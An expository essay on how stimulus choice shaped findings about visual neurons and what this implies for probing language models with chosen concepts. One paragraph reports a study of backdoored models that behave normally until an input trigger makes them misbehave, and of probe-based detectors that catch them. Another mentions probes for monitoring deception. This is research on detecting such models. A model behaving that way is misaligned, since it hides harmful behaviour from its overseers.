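# How stimulus choice misled neuroscience, and what it implies for probing artificial networks with chosen concepts

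## Tuning experiments, concept probes and the streetlight problem

Neuroscientists learn what a sensory neuron does mostly by presenting things to an animal and recording how the neuron responds. The things they present, called the stimulus set, limit what they can learn. If the set contains only striped patterns, the recordings show how the neuron responds to stripes but don't show how it would respond to a face or a leaf.

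Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of artificial neural networks, often work in much the same way. They choose a concept that people already have a word for, collect examples with and without it, and test whether the network's internal activity differs between the two. Such studies, whether of brains or networks, are hypothesis-driven, meaning that the researcher picks the stimuli or labels to test an idea fixed in advance. In a data-driven study, the researcher records responses to a broad set of inputs and uses an algorithm to find whatever structure they contain.

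Neuroscientists have been experimenting with hand-picked stimuli for far longer than interpretability researchers have been probing networks with chosen concepts. They have had decades to learn which results held up and which they had to expand or abandon, and they have even run their standard analyses on a microprocessor, whose workings engineers already understand. That history could guide interpretability researchers if tuning experiments and concept probes are similar enough to compare.

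### A tuning experiment

The standard tool for describing a sensory neuron is the tuning curve. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define it as a plot of the neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. The firing rate is the number of spikes, or brief electrical pulses, the neuron produces per second. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1*, measured several hundred such curves in two anaesthetised macaque monkeys. They used new electrodes that could record hundreds of neurons at once, but otherwise followed the classical steps.

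They worked in V1, the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing in primates. They chose to vary the direction of a drifting grating, a small patch of parallel stripes. Each patch spanned 1.5 degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about two), and the team placed it on the part of the screen where the neurons responded. The gratings drifted in 36 directions, ten degrees apart, in shuffled order. Each appeared five or ten times, for one second each time. The team also tried four stripe widths and kept the responses to the best one.

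Next came the counting. For each direction the researchers took the mean firing rate while the grating was on, which gave 36 numbers per neuron. Most neurons had two peaks half a turn apart, because the same stripes can drift either way. To describe tuning for orientation alone, the team fitted a smooth curve:

$$y = a_0 + a_1\, e^{a_2(\cos(2x - 2a_3) - 1)}$$

Here $x$ is the orientation and $y$ is the response. $a_0$ is the background rate, $a_1$ the height of the hump, $a_2$ its narrowness and $a_3$ the orientation at its peak. The curve fitted well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit.

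The orientation at the peak is the neuron's "preferred orientation", and it usually becomes the neuron's name: a vertical cell, a 30-degree cell. A second number says how sharp the preference is. The orientation index takes the response to the preferred orientation, subtracts the response to the perpendicular one, and divides by the sum of the two:

$$OI = \frac{R_{pref} - R_{orth}}{R_{pref} + R_{orth}}$$

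The median index in these recordings was about 0.7, which means between five and six times as many spikes for the preferred stripes as for the perpendicular ones. Neuroscientists call a neuron selective if it responds more to some stimuli than to others, so selectivity is always relative to the stimuli presented. Both terms in the index are responses to gratings, so a neuron's score would be the same even if it fired twice as much for a corner or a curve as for its best grating.

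The choice of stimulus also determines which neurons researchers can plot a tuning curve for. Zhu and colleagues isolated 1,833 neurons and analysed the 661 whose firing changed reliably when a grating appeared and reached at least three spikes per second for the best grating. This rule is sensible because nobody can draw an orientation curve for a neuron that barely fires. Anaesthesia may have quietened some of the other 1,172 neurons, some may have had receptive fields elsewhere, and some may have needed a different kind of image. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using recordings made with gratings.

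Naming the neuron after its peak is also an interpretation, even for someone who cares only about gratings. The tuning curve is flat at its peak, so turning the stripes slightly hardly changes the firing there, but changes it a lot on the steep flanks. Butts and Goldman calculated which stimuli a model neuron with a bell-shaped curve encodes best. These lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak when noise caused little variation in the responses from trial to trial, but moved to the peak itself when the noise was four times larger. The curve can also change with factors other than the variable the experimenter selected, and *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists stimulus contrast, the animal's movement and the state of the brain among them.

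V4, a middle stage of visual processing, and the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late one, also matter for what follows. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the input, and the pattern within it, that changes the neuron's response. Receptive fields become larger and more complex from V1 to V4 to IT. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* puts their typical width at 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1 near the centre of gaze, 2 to 10 degrees in V4 and 10 to 30 degrees in IT. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* reports that V1 neurons respond to features such as orientation and contrast, V4 neurons to curvature and the relative position of parts, and IT neurons to complex shapes, faces and places.

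These descriptions depend on the measurement conditions. The receptive fields of IT neurons are about 70 degrees across when a single object appears on a blank screen. *Finding and recognizing objects in natural scenes* reports that the same neurons' receptive fields shrink to a radius of as little as 8 degrees when a complex natural scene replaces the blank background.

### A concept probe

A language model is an artificial network trained to predict text. It breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, and each number is the output of a single artificial neuron, or unit. A concept probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a human-labelled concept from the activations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025),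 a probe requires a labelling function, which is a rule or person that assigns each input a value for the concept. Training a linear probe also yields a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units that stands for the concept.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the linear probe as

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and the constant that training adjusts, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no concept that comes to a weighted sum, squashed into a number between 0 and 1.

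A recent example follows the tuning experiment almost step for step. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) chose four concepts, one of them ambition, and wrote a definition for each. They then wanted texts that differed in ambition and as little else as possible. They took sentence patterns from old books on Project Gutenberg and had a commercial language model write a pair of texts on each pattern, one with ambition and one without. In one pair, the first text has a man announcing that he is aiming for a million followers, and the second has a woman posting that she needs her followers to see something. The team tuned the instructions of a second prompted model until it agreed with human labellers on more than 90% of at least 360 examples, then used it to check the labels. They kept only pairs whose two texts got opposite labels, which left 11,854 labelled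 texts, a collection known as a probe dataset.

The researchers fed every text into Llama-3-8B, an open language model with 32 layers, and recorded the last token's 4,096 activations at each layer. They trained a linear classifier on 70% of the texts, used 10% for adjustments and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%. The ambition probe was 81% accurate in layer 1, 91% in layer 15 and 92% in layer 32, compared with about 50% for guessing.

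The probe's accuracy could come from the network's processing, the probe's own flexibility, or the words in the texts. When the team scrambled the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, but this is a weak control because a classifier trained on meaningless labels has no way to beat chance on the real ones. Shrinking the probe is a better test. With only 80 adjustable weights instead of 4,096, it still reached 80% in layer 15 and 88% in layer 32, so the result does not depend on a large and flexible classifier. But a probe trained on the plain average of the word vectors, before the network's layers had processed anything, reached 87%, so in texts of a few sentences the choice of words alone gives away most of the answer. Averaging failed only in longer stories, where ambition appeared in two sentences out of 32. In those stories, the last-token probe's output still rose at the ambitious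 sentences and fell after them.

Abdelwahab and colleagues caution that the probe may be less accurate on text from other sources, because the same model wrote both the training and test texts. Even a perfect score would show only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues stress that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that the network never uses again.

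Side by side, the two experiments look like this:

| | Tuning experiment | Concept probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | A property, such as orientation | A concept, such as ambition |
| Inputs | Stimulus set: gratings drifting in 36 directions | Probe dataset: 11,854 labelled texts |
| Object of study | A neuron | A unit, or a direction across many units |
| Result | Tuning curve | Probe accuracy |
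| Usual conclusion | "This neuron is tuned to vertical" | "This layer encodes ambition" |

The analogy between tuning curves and probes is imperfect, because a tuning curve describes how the response depends on the stimulus, while a probe predicts the label from the activity. Neuroscientists also make predictions in that direction, which they call decoding. Zhu and colleagues used the spike counts of ten neighbouring neurons to train classifiers to identify which of two orientations had been shown. One of their methods was logistic regression, a linear classifier much like the ambition probe. In the same recordings, the orientation index was about as high for neurons in layer 4C, where signals from the eyes enter V1, as for the rest. But in the four recordings that stayed within a single column of similarly tuned cells, classifiers using 4C neurons beat those using neurons from the upper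 and deep layers by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points. The team traced the advantage to more reliable firing from one repeat to the next, which an average hides. A decoder can therefore detect what a tuning curve misses, so the choice of summary matters as well as the choice of stimuli. Neither analysis shows how the neurons respond to stimuli outside the tested set.

### Two meanings of "streetlight"

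The streetlight problem takes its name from an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search, then asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the story in 1964 as a warning about method in the social sciences. Noam Chomsky read it more forgivingly, saying that science has no choice but to look where the light is. That seems right but incomplete. Gratings were a reasonable thing to show a V1 neuron, and ambition is a reasonable thing to look for in a language model, but it is a mistake to assume that the stimuli or concepts we chose to test cover everything there is to find.

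The streetlight story fits two habits in interpretability research. One is to pick tasks because they are easy to study. Adding numbers in a toy network, for example, has one right answer and a short list of plausible methods, but a researcher could explain it fully and still learn little about how a large model writes a legal brief. The other habit is to look only for concepts one can already name, which can happen even when the task is hard and realistic. This second habit resembles a neuroscientist's choice of stimuli and is the main concern here. Probing encourages this habit because a researcher has to label examples of a concept before training a probe for it, so a concept that nobody thought to label gets no probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* counts this need for carefully chosen data on well-defined concepts as one of probing's two main challenges.

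Probing for a chosen concept still makes sense for some purposes. Someone who wants to monitor a model for deception needs a detector for deception and has little use for a catalogue of everything else. Abdelwahab and colleagues make this argument against the main data-driven alternative, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few learned features without any concept labels. Nobody can specify in advance which features it will produce, and they consider this a serious defect where trust is at stake. Barez and colleagues assign labelled methods to concepts known beforehand and sparse autoencoders to exploration.

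A detector built from a named concept can even catch something absent from its examples. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that behave normally until a trigger in the input makes them misbehave. The experimenters built a detector from little more than a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, though its examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that the trigger changed the model's activity so much that many directions would have separated the two groups. The detector's success is therefore poor evidence that the model had a concept of danger in the direction the detector used.

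A name for a neuron or for a direction in a network can fit the data and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes in its survey of failures that the fit can also change with the examples. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) think that neuroscientists, after decades of studying a system at least as complex, can point out pitfalls for interpretability researchers to avoid. Whether they can depends on what happened when neuroscientists tried stimuli beyond the ones they had usually chosen. Going by their record, what should anyone who probes a network for chosen concepts expect?

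## What visual neuroscientists found with the stimuli they chose

### The edge of a glass slide

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in 1958, in Stephen Kuffler's laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Kuffler had shown that retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's signals towards the brain, have round receptive fields in which light on the centre excites the cell and light on the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way about. Hubel recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), that they planned to map cortical cells with the same small spots Kuffler had used on the retina. They also used the same equipment, which projected spots of light into the eye through holes in metal plates. For a dark spot, they slid in a piece of glass with a black dot glued to it.

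After about a month, Hubel and Wiesel still could not get the cells to respond to spots or rings. Then one day they recorded from a single cell for nine hours. It gave no response for the first three or four hours, then a few vague ones. As they were pushing the glass slide into its slot, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the black dot on the slide, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of orientations. According to Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*, reinserting the slide didn't work at first, and Wiesel remembered that they then thought of changing the angle of its edge.

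Hubel and Wiesel spent months making sure that they weren't looking at an optical artefact. Hubel thought the best evidence against an artefact was that several cells, recorded one after another as the electrode advanced, had different preferred orientations.

Hubel and Wiesel did not mention the accident in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959). They recorded several hundred cells in 24 cats and based their findings on 45 cells that they studied for two to nine hours each. The paper also shows that spots could produce weak responses. One cell responded weakly to a one-degree spot in the middle of its receptive field and not at all to an eight-degree spot that covered the whole field. The same cell responded strongly to a vertical slit of light one degree wide and eight degrees long, but not to a horizontal slit of the same size.

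The map they had made with spots explains why. Light excited this cell within a narrow vertical strip and inhibited it on either side. A vertical slit fills the strip and misses the flanks, while a horizontal one covers a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancel. The responses to spots were accurate, but a researcher who had tried only spots and ranked them by spike count would have concluded that the cell responded weakly, and best to small spots in the middle of its receptive field.

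Some of the other cells fired too little in response to small spots to be mapped. Richard Jung and his co-workers had earlier used an even poorer stimulus, diffuse light over the whole eye, and got responses from only about half the units they recorded in the same area. Hubel and Wiesel suspected that many of the units that responded were incoming fibres and not cortical cells.

Orientation tuning has held up very well since 1959. Zhu and colleagues, for example, recently measured it in several hundred tuning curves using drifting gratings. Hubel and Wiesel were cautious about how complete their account was, warning that 45 cells were a small sample, that their electrodes may have missed small or quiet cells, and that other kinds of receptive field might turn up. They also chose not to sort the cells into classes yet.

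### Simple cells, complex cells and the modulation ratio

Hubel and Wiesel sorted the cells within a few years. They called a cell "simple" if its receptive field divided into excitatory and inhibitory strips. A line must have the right orientation and position to excite a simple cell, and moving it sideways usually makes the response drop sharply. A "complex" cell also needs the right orientation, but the line can lie anywhere in its receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell gets its input from many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions.

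Some cells, perhaps 10 to 20% of those in the area, respond less when a line grows beyond a certain length, which is called end-stopping. Hubel and Wiesel treated these cells as a third class and named them "hypercomplex" because they took them for the next step in the hierarchy. Bogdan Dreher then found end-stopping in cells that were otherwise simple. Hubel conceded that the name had become awkward and that "simple end-stopped" and "complex end-stopped" were probably better. End-stopping was real, but both simple and complex cells could have it.

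Are the two remaining classes any safer? Hubel and Wiesel had sorted cells by hand, using bars and spots. Later researchers wanted a number, and they got one from drifting gratings. As the stripes pass over a simple cell, its firing rises and falls with each stripe. A complex cell doesn't care where the stripes are, so its firing goes up and stays up. The modulation ratio compares the two kinds of change:

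$$\text{modulation ratio} = \frac{F_1}{F_0}$$

$F_0$ is the average increase in firing over the resting rate, and $F_1$ is how much the firing rises and falls in step with the stripes. Researchers call a cell simple if the ratio $F_1/F_0$ is above 1 and complex if it is below 1.

Bernt Skottun and colleagues gathered the evidence for this rule in 1991. In one set of 391 cat cells, experimenters had mapped the receptive fields by hand and labelled 231 cells simple and 160 complex. The ratio agreed with the labels for virtually every cell, and the few exceptions had ratios close to 1. Skottun and colleagues also plotted the ratio for 1,061 cat cells from five laboratories and 513 monkey cells from two. The ratios form two humps with a dip between them, and many neuroscientists took this as proof that V1 contains two distinct kinds of cell. Olshausen reproduced these results in *What is the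 other 85% of V1 doing?* and asked whether the categories are real or come from stimulating neurons with bars of light.

In 2002, Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach offered a different explanation for the two humps. A neuron fires only when its membrane potential, the voltage across its outer membrane, passes a threshold, and they argued that this threshold alone could split a single continuous population into two humps. Suppose that a drifting grating raises a cell's voltage by 10 millivolts on average, with a ripple of 4 millivolts up and down. The ratio of ripple to average is then 0.4 for the voltage. If the cell starts to fire at 6 millivolts above rest, at a rate proportional to the excess, the average excess is 4 millivolts and the ripple is still 4, so the ratio for the spikes is 1. When the ripple is much larger, the threshold cuts off the troughs, and the spike ratio can never go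 above 2. The threshold therefore spreads out the ratios in the middle of the range and crowds together those at the top, so one hump in the voltage ratios can become two in the spike ratios.

According to Mata and Ringach (2005), in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions*, Nicholas Priebe and colleagues confirmed the idea in 2004. One could still fairly object that the modulation ratio measures only indirectly what Hubel and Wiesel had looked at, which was whether the regions that respond to light and to dark lie side by side or overlap. Measuring the regions themselves might reveal the classes clearly.

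Mata and Ringach flashed small bright and dark dots at random places and mapped where each kind raised the firing of 300 cells in macaque V1. Most of their measures of overlap between the bright and dark regions had two humps when plotted across cells, like the modulation ratio. But the distance between the two regions, divided by their size, had only one. When they built model cells with distances drawn from that single hump, the models reproduced the two-humped measures as well. The choice of stimulus still excluded a few cells that were very selective for direction of motion, because they did not respond to the dots at all.

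A cell's label as simple or complex can also change with the contrast of the grating. *Complex Cells Increase Their Phase Sensitivity at Low Contrasts and Following Adaptation* reports that cells classified as simple at full contrast, with black and white stripes, kept the same ratios at low contrast, while the ratios of cells classified as complex rose, in many cases past 1. The usual rule would reclassify the cells that passed 1 as simple, though only the contrast had changed.

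The dispute isn't settled. Mata and Ringach pointed to Larry Abbott and Frances Chance for a different view, and Fournier, Monier and colleagues, who recorded membrane potentials in cat V1, said it was an open issue whether the two classes reflect two kinds of input. The contrast between a strongly simple cell and a strongly complex one seems reliable, since bars, gratings and dots all reveal it. But the two humps can't establish a natural gap between the classes, because a threshold and a choice of index can produce the same humps without one.

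### The cell that responded to a hand

Charles Gross, David Bender and Carlos Rocha-Miranda took the same approach to IT, much further along the visual pathway. In 1969 they reported that its neurons had very large receptive fields, which almost always included the centre of gaze. Many of the neurons were sensitive to the stimulus properties the team had set out to vary, such as size, shape, colour and orientation.

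One cell had not responded to any light stimulus they tried. Then, they reported in a longer paper in 1972, they waved a hand at the screen and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next twelve hours cutting shapes out of paper to find what had triggered it. When they ranked the shapes by how strongly the cell responded, they found no simple physical property that matched the ranking. The best match was how much each shape looked, to them, like the shadow of a monkey's hand.

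This is weak evidence for a "hand cell". It comes from one neuron, the experimenters judged the resemblance by eye, and they made the cutouts after they already had a hand in mind. A shape they never thought to cut out might have worked better. The episode did clearly show that the earlier stimuli were inadequate for this cell, which could respond even though the experimenters had been about to record that it didn't.

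In 1984 Robert Desimone, Thomas Albright, Gross and Charles Bruce tested IT neurons with bars and edges and also with models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. Many of the responsive cells responded to nearly every stimulus. Others were selective for shape, colour or texture. The team concluded that most IT neurons are not detectors for complex objects, although a separate group did respond selectively to faces. The earlier finding with the hand was a good reason to try richer stimuli, but it was not representative of IT as a whole.

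The hand and the glass slide were both accidents outside the planned stimulus set. Hubel and Wiesel noticed the response to the slide's edge because they were listening to the cell over a loudspeaker while they changed slides. If they had stored the spikes and later analysed only those that occurred during a planned stimulus, they would have missed it. Nobody can count the cells for which no such accident happened, so these two successes reveal little about how often a planned set leaves out the stimulus a cell responds to.

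### Two accounts of V4

V4 is the clearest case of findings depending on the stimuli chosen. In 1993, Jack Gallant, Jochen Braun and David Van Essen tested 118 V4 cells with ordinary gratings, which they called Cartesian because the stripes are straight and parallel. They also used polar gratings, made of concentric rings or of spokes, and hyperbolic gratings, whose stripes bend away from each other. Of the cells tested, 16% responded significantly more to the polar or hyperbolic patterns than to the Cartesian ones, and 8% had the opposite preference. Among the cells selective for the polar or hyperbolic patterns, most common were those that preferred concentric rings.

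Roughly three quarters of the cells had no significant preference between the straight gratings and the others. But an experimenter who used only straight gratings could have measured tuning curves for many of the cells without learning that some of them responded better to rings.

For their 2001 study, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor built 366 closed shapes by combining convex and concave pieces of contour, and recorded from 109 V4 cells. They found that many cells were tuned to the curvature of the outline at a particular place on the shape. A cell might respond to a sharp point at the lower left, whatever the rest of the outline looked like.

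Both teams measured what they said they measured, and the finding that V4 neurons are tuned to certain kinds of gratings doesn't conflict with the finding that they are tuned to curvature at a certain place. Concentric rings are full of curves, so a cell tuned to curvature could well respond to them. But a grating that fills the receptive field has no outline, so it can't reveal that a cell responds only when a curve is on the left side of an object. The closed shapes contain no repeating stripes, so they can't show whether a cell's response depends on the spacing of a texture.

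Charles Cadieu and colleagues gave some support to this reading in 2007 with a model of V4. The model combined the outputs of simpler units that each detect a local pattern, and it could match individual cells' responses to Pasupathy and Connor's shapes. The same kind of model also reproduced how the population responds to bars and to non-Cartesian gratings. One mechanism can therefore look like two kinds of tuning, depending on which pictures are used to test it. That doesn't prove V4 works this way, but it means we don't need to choose between the two descriptions.

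Experimenters have continued to find more structure using shapes they choose. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* describes an experiment in which two macaques viewed bars, curves and corners while researchers imaged a patch of V4 about 3.4 millimetres square. Some parts of the patch were biased towards curves and others towards corners. This is an advance because it shows that cells with similar preferences sit together, but the map has regions for curves and corners partly because the researchers chose to test those shapes. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, where they say that descriptions of areas beyond V1 in terms of curvature, texture or faces arose one at a time, from stimulus sets researchers had assembled to test particular hypotheses. Nobody has a common framework for these areas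 comparable to the striped filters that describe V1.

### Corners and curves in V1

In the standard account of V1, which was thought to be well understood, neurons detect short oriented edges, and later areas combine these edges into corners and curves. *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested this account by measuring how V1 neurons responded to corners and curves.

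They drew 138 basic patterns and rotated and shifted them to make 9,500 stimuli. Of these, 1,600 were the usual bars, edges and gratings. The other 7,900 were more complex: corners, curves, crosses, and combinations such as rings and rays. The team showed the full set to one awake macaque and about half of it to another, whose neurons they could not track for as long. They recorded with two-photon calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. This let them follow hundreds of neighbouring cells in the upper layers of V1 at once, including cells an electrode might have missed.

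They counted a cell as preferring complex patterns only if it responded at least twice as strongly to its best complex pattern as to any bar, edge or grating. Of about 1,580 cells that responded strongly enough to analyse, 44% in one monkey and 51% in the other met this test. The 110 cells selective for curves responded on average more than four times as strongly to their best curve as to their best simple stimulus. For the 170 cells selective for corners, the average ratio was a little over three.

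The team took some of the patterns apart to test whether the cells were simply responding to a piece of line at the right angle within the curves. One cell responded best to a sharp corner, and turning either side of the corner or removing its tip or base weakened the response. Another responded to the smooth edge of a black disc, and a tiny bump or dent at the critical place almost abolished the response, although most of the edge was still there. Neither result fits a cell that only registers the orientation of a local edge.

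The comparison is biased toward complex patterns. There were nearly five times as many of them as simple ones, so a cell had more chances to meet a complex pattern that drove it strongly, or to score high on one by luck. The requirement of a twofold difference guards against small flukes, and nearly all the curve and corner cells passed a test of trial-to-trial reliability. Still, the exact percentages depend on the cutoff and the mix of patterns, and they apply only to the upper layers.

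More than 70% of the cells that preferred complex patterns were also significantly tuned to orientation. When Tang and colleagues looked only at the responses to bars and gratings, these cells had much the same range of orientation tuning and end-stopping as the cells that preferred simple lines. An experimenter using only gratings would have measured an accurate tuning curve, named the cell after its peak, and had no reason to suspect that the cell preferred complex patterns.

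A tuning result can be accurate for the stimuli shown and still be a poor account of what the neuron does. Recording more cells or using better statistics won't reveal the problem, and neither will repeating the experiment, because the same gratings will give the same curve.

Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, deliberately made the same mistake in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a small artificial network to sort pictures into ten classes, including cars and trucks, and then treated its truck unit as though it were a neuron of unknown function. When the test set included all ten classes, the unit was selective for trucks, and whether a picture showed a truck explained 61% of the variation in its activity. When they left the trucks out, it looked like a car unit, with cars explaining 30% of the variation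 (p < 0.001). That finding is true, because the unit does respond more to cars than to birds or frogs, but it would be wrong to conclude that it is a car unit.

Tang and colleagues couldn't check their results against a known answer, as one can with the network's truck unit, whose purpose somebody decided in advance. They had found the best of 9,500 black-and-white patterns for a V1 cell, and a picture they didn't draw may be a better stimulus. By their own reasoning, then, they went too far when they wrote of finding a cell's "true preference" once they showed it a suitable curve.

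Two studies suggest that the finding is at least not an artifact of one counting method. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) imaged macaque V1 with gratings and with plaids, which are two overlaid gratings at different angles. Many of the neurons that had no orientation tuning responded strongly to plaids. A study with only gratings would have classed them as untuned or might have missed them altogether. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, used two kinds of model to predict the responses in Tang's recordings. One used the standard striped filters. The other used filters that an algorithm had learned from photographs of natural scenes, many of them shaped like curves, corners or crosses. The learned filters gave better predictions, and their advantage was larger for the cells that Tang and colleagues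 had identified as preferring complex patterns. This supports Tang and colleagues' sorting of the cells, but it doesn't test any stimulus outside the original 9,500.

A 2023 conference abstract, *A Large Dataset of Macaque V1 Responses to Natural Images*, warned that Tang's result might itself be biased because it relied on artificial patterns chosen by the experimenters. The researchers instead showed three macaques between 30,000 and 50,000 natural images while recording from 1,689 V1 neurons.

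## How a limited stimulus set produces a misleading result

Replacing hand-drawn patterns with tens of thousands of photographs deals with one kind of bias, but a stimulus set can mislead in at least four ways, even when the recordings are perfect. It may lack the stimulus that drives the neuron most. Two of its properties may always occur together, so nobody can tell which one the neuron responds to. It may hold constant something that changes how the neuron responds to everything else. Or the stimuli may differ in so few ways that the activity of a population of neurons looks simpler than it is.

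### When the best stimulus is missing

A neuron might fire 10 spikes per second for a curve, and 4 more if the stimulus has the neuron's preferred orientation. A researcher who shows it only straight lines would get 4 spikes per second at the preferred orientation and none at the perpendicular one. The orientation index would then be 4/4 = 1, the highest possible score, so the neuron would look like a pure orientation detector.

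Now suppose that half the stimuli are curved, half have the preferred orientation, and the two properties are independent. The responses, in spikes per second, are:

| | Preferred orientation | Perpendicular orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 0 |
| Curved | 14 | 10 |
| Average | 9 | 5 |

The index falls to 4/14, or 0.29. A property that is present half the time and adds $a$ spikes contributes $a^2/4$ to the variance in firing, which is 25 for curvature and 4 for orientation. Curvature therefore explains 25/29 of the variance, or 86%.

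The neuron is the same in both experiments, and each index is correct for its own stimuli. Even when the researcher includes curves, the results depend on their proportion. If only one stimulus in a hundred is a curve, the index goes back up to 0.95 and curvature explains about 20% of the variance. The effects themselves, 10 spikes for a curve and 4 for the orientation, stay the same in any set that varies both properties, so they are better to report than an index or a percentage, at least for a neuron that simply adds them.

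The truck unit in Bae and colleagues' network, which looked like a car unit once they left out the trucks, is a case of this error. The car label explained 30% of the variance, only about half as much as the truck label had. In a real experiment, 30% would probably still pass for a success, because neuroscientists are used to leaving much of a neuron's activity unexplained. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that a linear model of the image predicted on average less than a quarter of the variance in mouse V1 neurons' responses to photographs, after correcting for noise.

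Bae and colleagues repeated the simulation with ResNet18, a widely used image-recognition network, and its truck unit also responded considerably to cars. The first network sorted only 53% of the pictures correctly, so its truck unit might have responded to cars because the network confused them with trucks. ResNet18 sorted 94.6% correctly after some further training, which makes that explanation less likely.

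Leaving out alternatives can also inflate a decoder's score. In another simulation, the team trained a linear classifier on the first network's last hidden layer to decide whether a picture showed a cat. The classifier recognised 82% of the cats, while the network, which had to choose among ten classes, recognised 28%. Guessing would score 50% for the classifier and 10% for the network, so a researcher who saw only the 82% could overrate how well the layer separates cats from everything else. The simulation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the team tested the classifier only on cats, so answering "cat" too often could not lower its score. With ResNet18, the gap was smaller, at 91% against 85%.

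### When two properties always come together

To demonstrate a second kind of error, Bae and colleagues added one veterinary hospital's logo to their cat pictures and another's to their dog pictures. Each logo was 80% transparent and covered 5 by 5 pixels near the bottom of a 32-by-32-pixel picture. A network trained on the original pictures got 38% of the cats and dogs right, compared with about 10% for random guessing among its ten classes. A network trained on the pictures with logos got 78% right.

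The team traced the connections back from each of the second network's output units to the pixels, and found that the logos accounted for most of the activity of the cat and dog units. Anyone who hadn't noticed the logos would conclude that the network had become good at recognising cats and dogs. The tracing method is rough. When the team fed the reconstructed images back into the network, it classified eight of the ten correctly. ResNet18 gave the same result with a different mapping method, and its accuracy rose from 90% to 100% when the logos were present.

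Neuroscientists often sort neurons in the primary sensory cortex by brushing the skin softly and then pinching it with forceps. If a neuron responds much more to the pinch, they say it encodes pain. But forceps also differ from a brush in texture. Bae's team describes a study by Kim and colleagues that took texture into account and found that most of the neurons that had seemed to encode painfulness were highly selective for texture and only weakly selective for painfulness.

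A line of algebra shows why the original test could not have revealed this. Let $x$ stand for painfulness and $z$ for texture, and suppose that the neuron's response is

$$r = ax + bz$$

If the painful stimulus is always the one with the forceps' texture, then $x = z$ on every trial and the response is $(a+b)x$. The data determine the sum $a+b$ but not $a$ or $b$ separately. If the pinch adds 12 spikes per second, painfulness might contribute all 12, or 6, or none, and the recordings would be the same in each case. Testing a painful stimulus that feels like a brush, or a harmless one that feels like forceps, would distinguish these cases.

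In many experiments the two properties are only partly correlated. Statistical methods can then separate their effects, but the estimates are less certain. For a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$. To get the same precision, the researcher needs about five times as many trials at a correlation of 0.9, and about fifty times as many at 0.99, than if the properties were uncorrelated.

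Experimenters can separate the effects of two correlated properties only if they can measure both, and they often recognise that one they haven't measured might matter. Allen and colleagues found that a mouse's thirst affected neural activity across its brain, but they recognised that arousal, which is correlated with thirst, might have more influence. Sauerbrei and colleagues, who recorded from the cerebellum of freely moving mice, could measure speed, acceleration, tilt and muscle activity, but they acknowledged that the neurons might mainly follow something else.

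### When the context stays fixed

The imaginary neuron with the curves added up its two effects. Many real neurons don't, and for them even the size of an effect depends on the rest of the stimulus. Take a neuron whose response above its resting rate is

$$r = x + xy = x(1+y)$$

where $x$ is the contrast of a line inside the receptive field and $y$ describes what surrounds it. The slope of the response against contrast is $1+y$. A laboratory that keeps the surround blank, with $y = 0$, measures a slope of 1. One that happens to use a surround with $y = 1$ gets 2, and one that uses a surround with $y = -1$ gets 0 and concludes that the neuron ignores the line. All three have measured correctly, and none of them can tell from its own data that the surround matters.

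Something like this happens in V1. Olshausen reproduces results from a 1992 experiment in which James Knierim and David Van Essen showed monkeys a small oriented element inside a neuron's receptive field, either alone or surrounded by a texture of similar elements. The texture reduced the response by 34% on average across 122 cells. One cell's response fell by 85%, and another's fell by 42% even though the surrounding elements alone slightly excited it.

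In 41% of the cells, the amount of suppression also differed significantly between the two textures tested. The great majority of these cells fired more when the surrounding elements had a different orientation from the central one. Most tuning curves are measured on a blank screen, so they don't show these effects. Blank-screen measurements also don't show that the receptive fields of some IT neurons shrink in a complex scene.

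Suppressing a neuron's firing doesn't always lose information. Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 neurons while playing movies that simulated natural viewing. When they enlarged the picture to four times the diameter of the receptive field, each spike carried on average 1.85 times as much information about the stimulus. A researcher who only counted spikes would have thought the larger picture was a worse stimulus.

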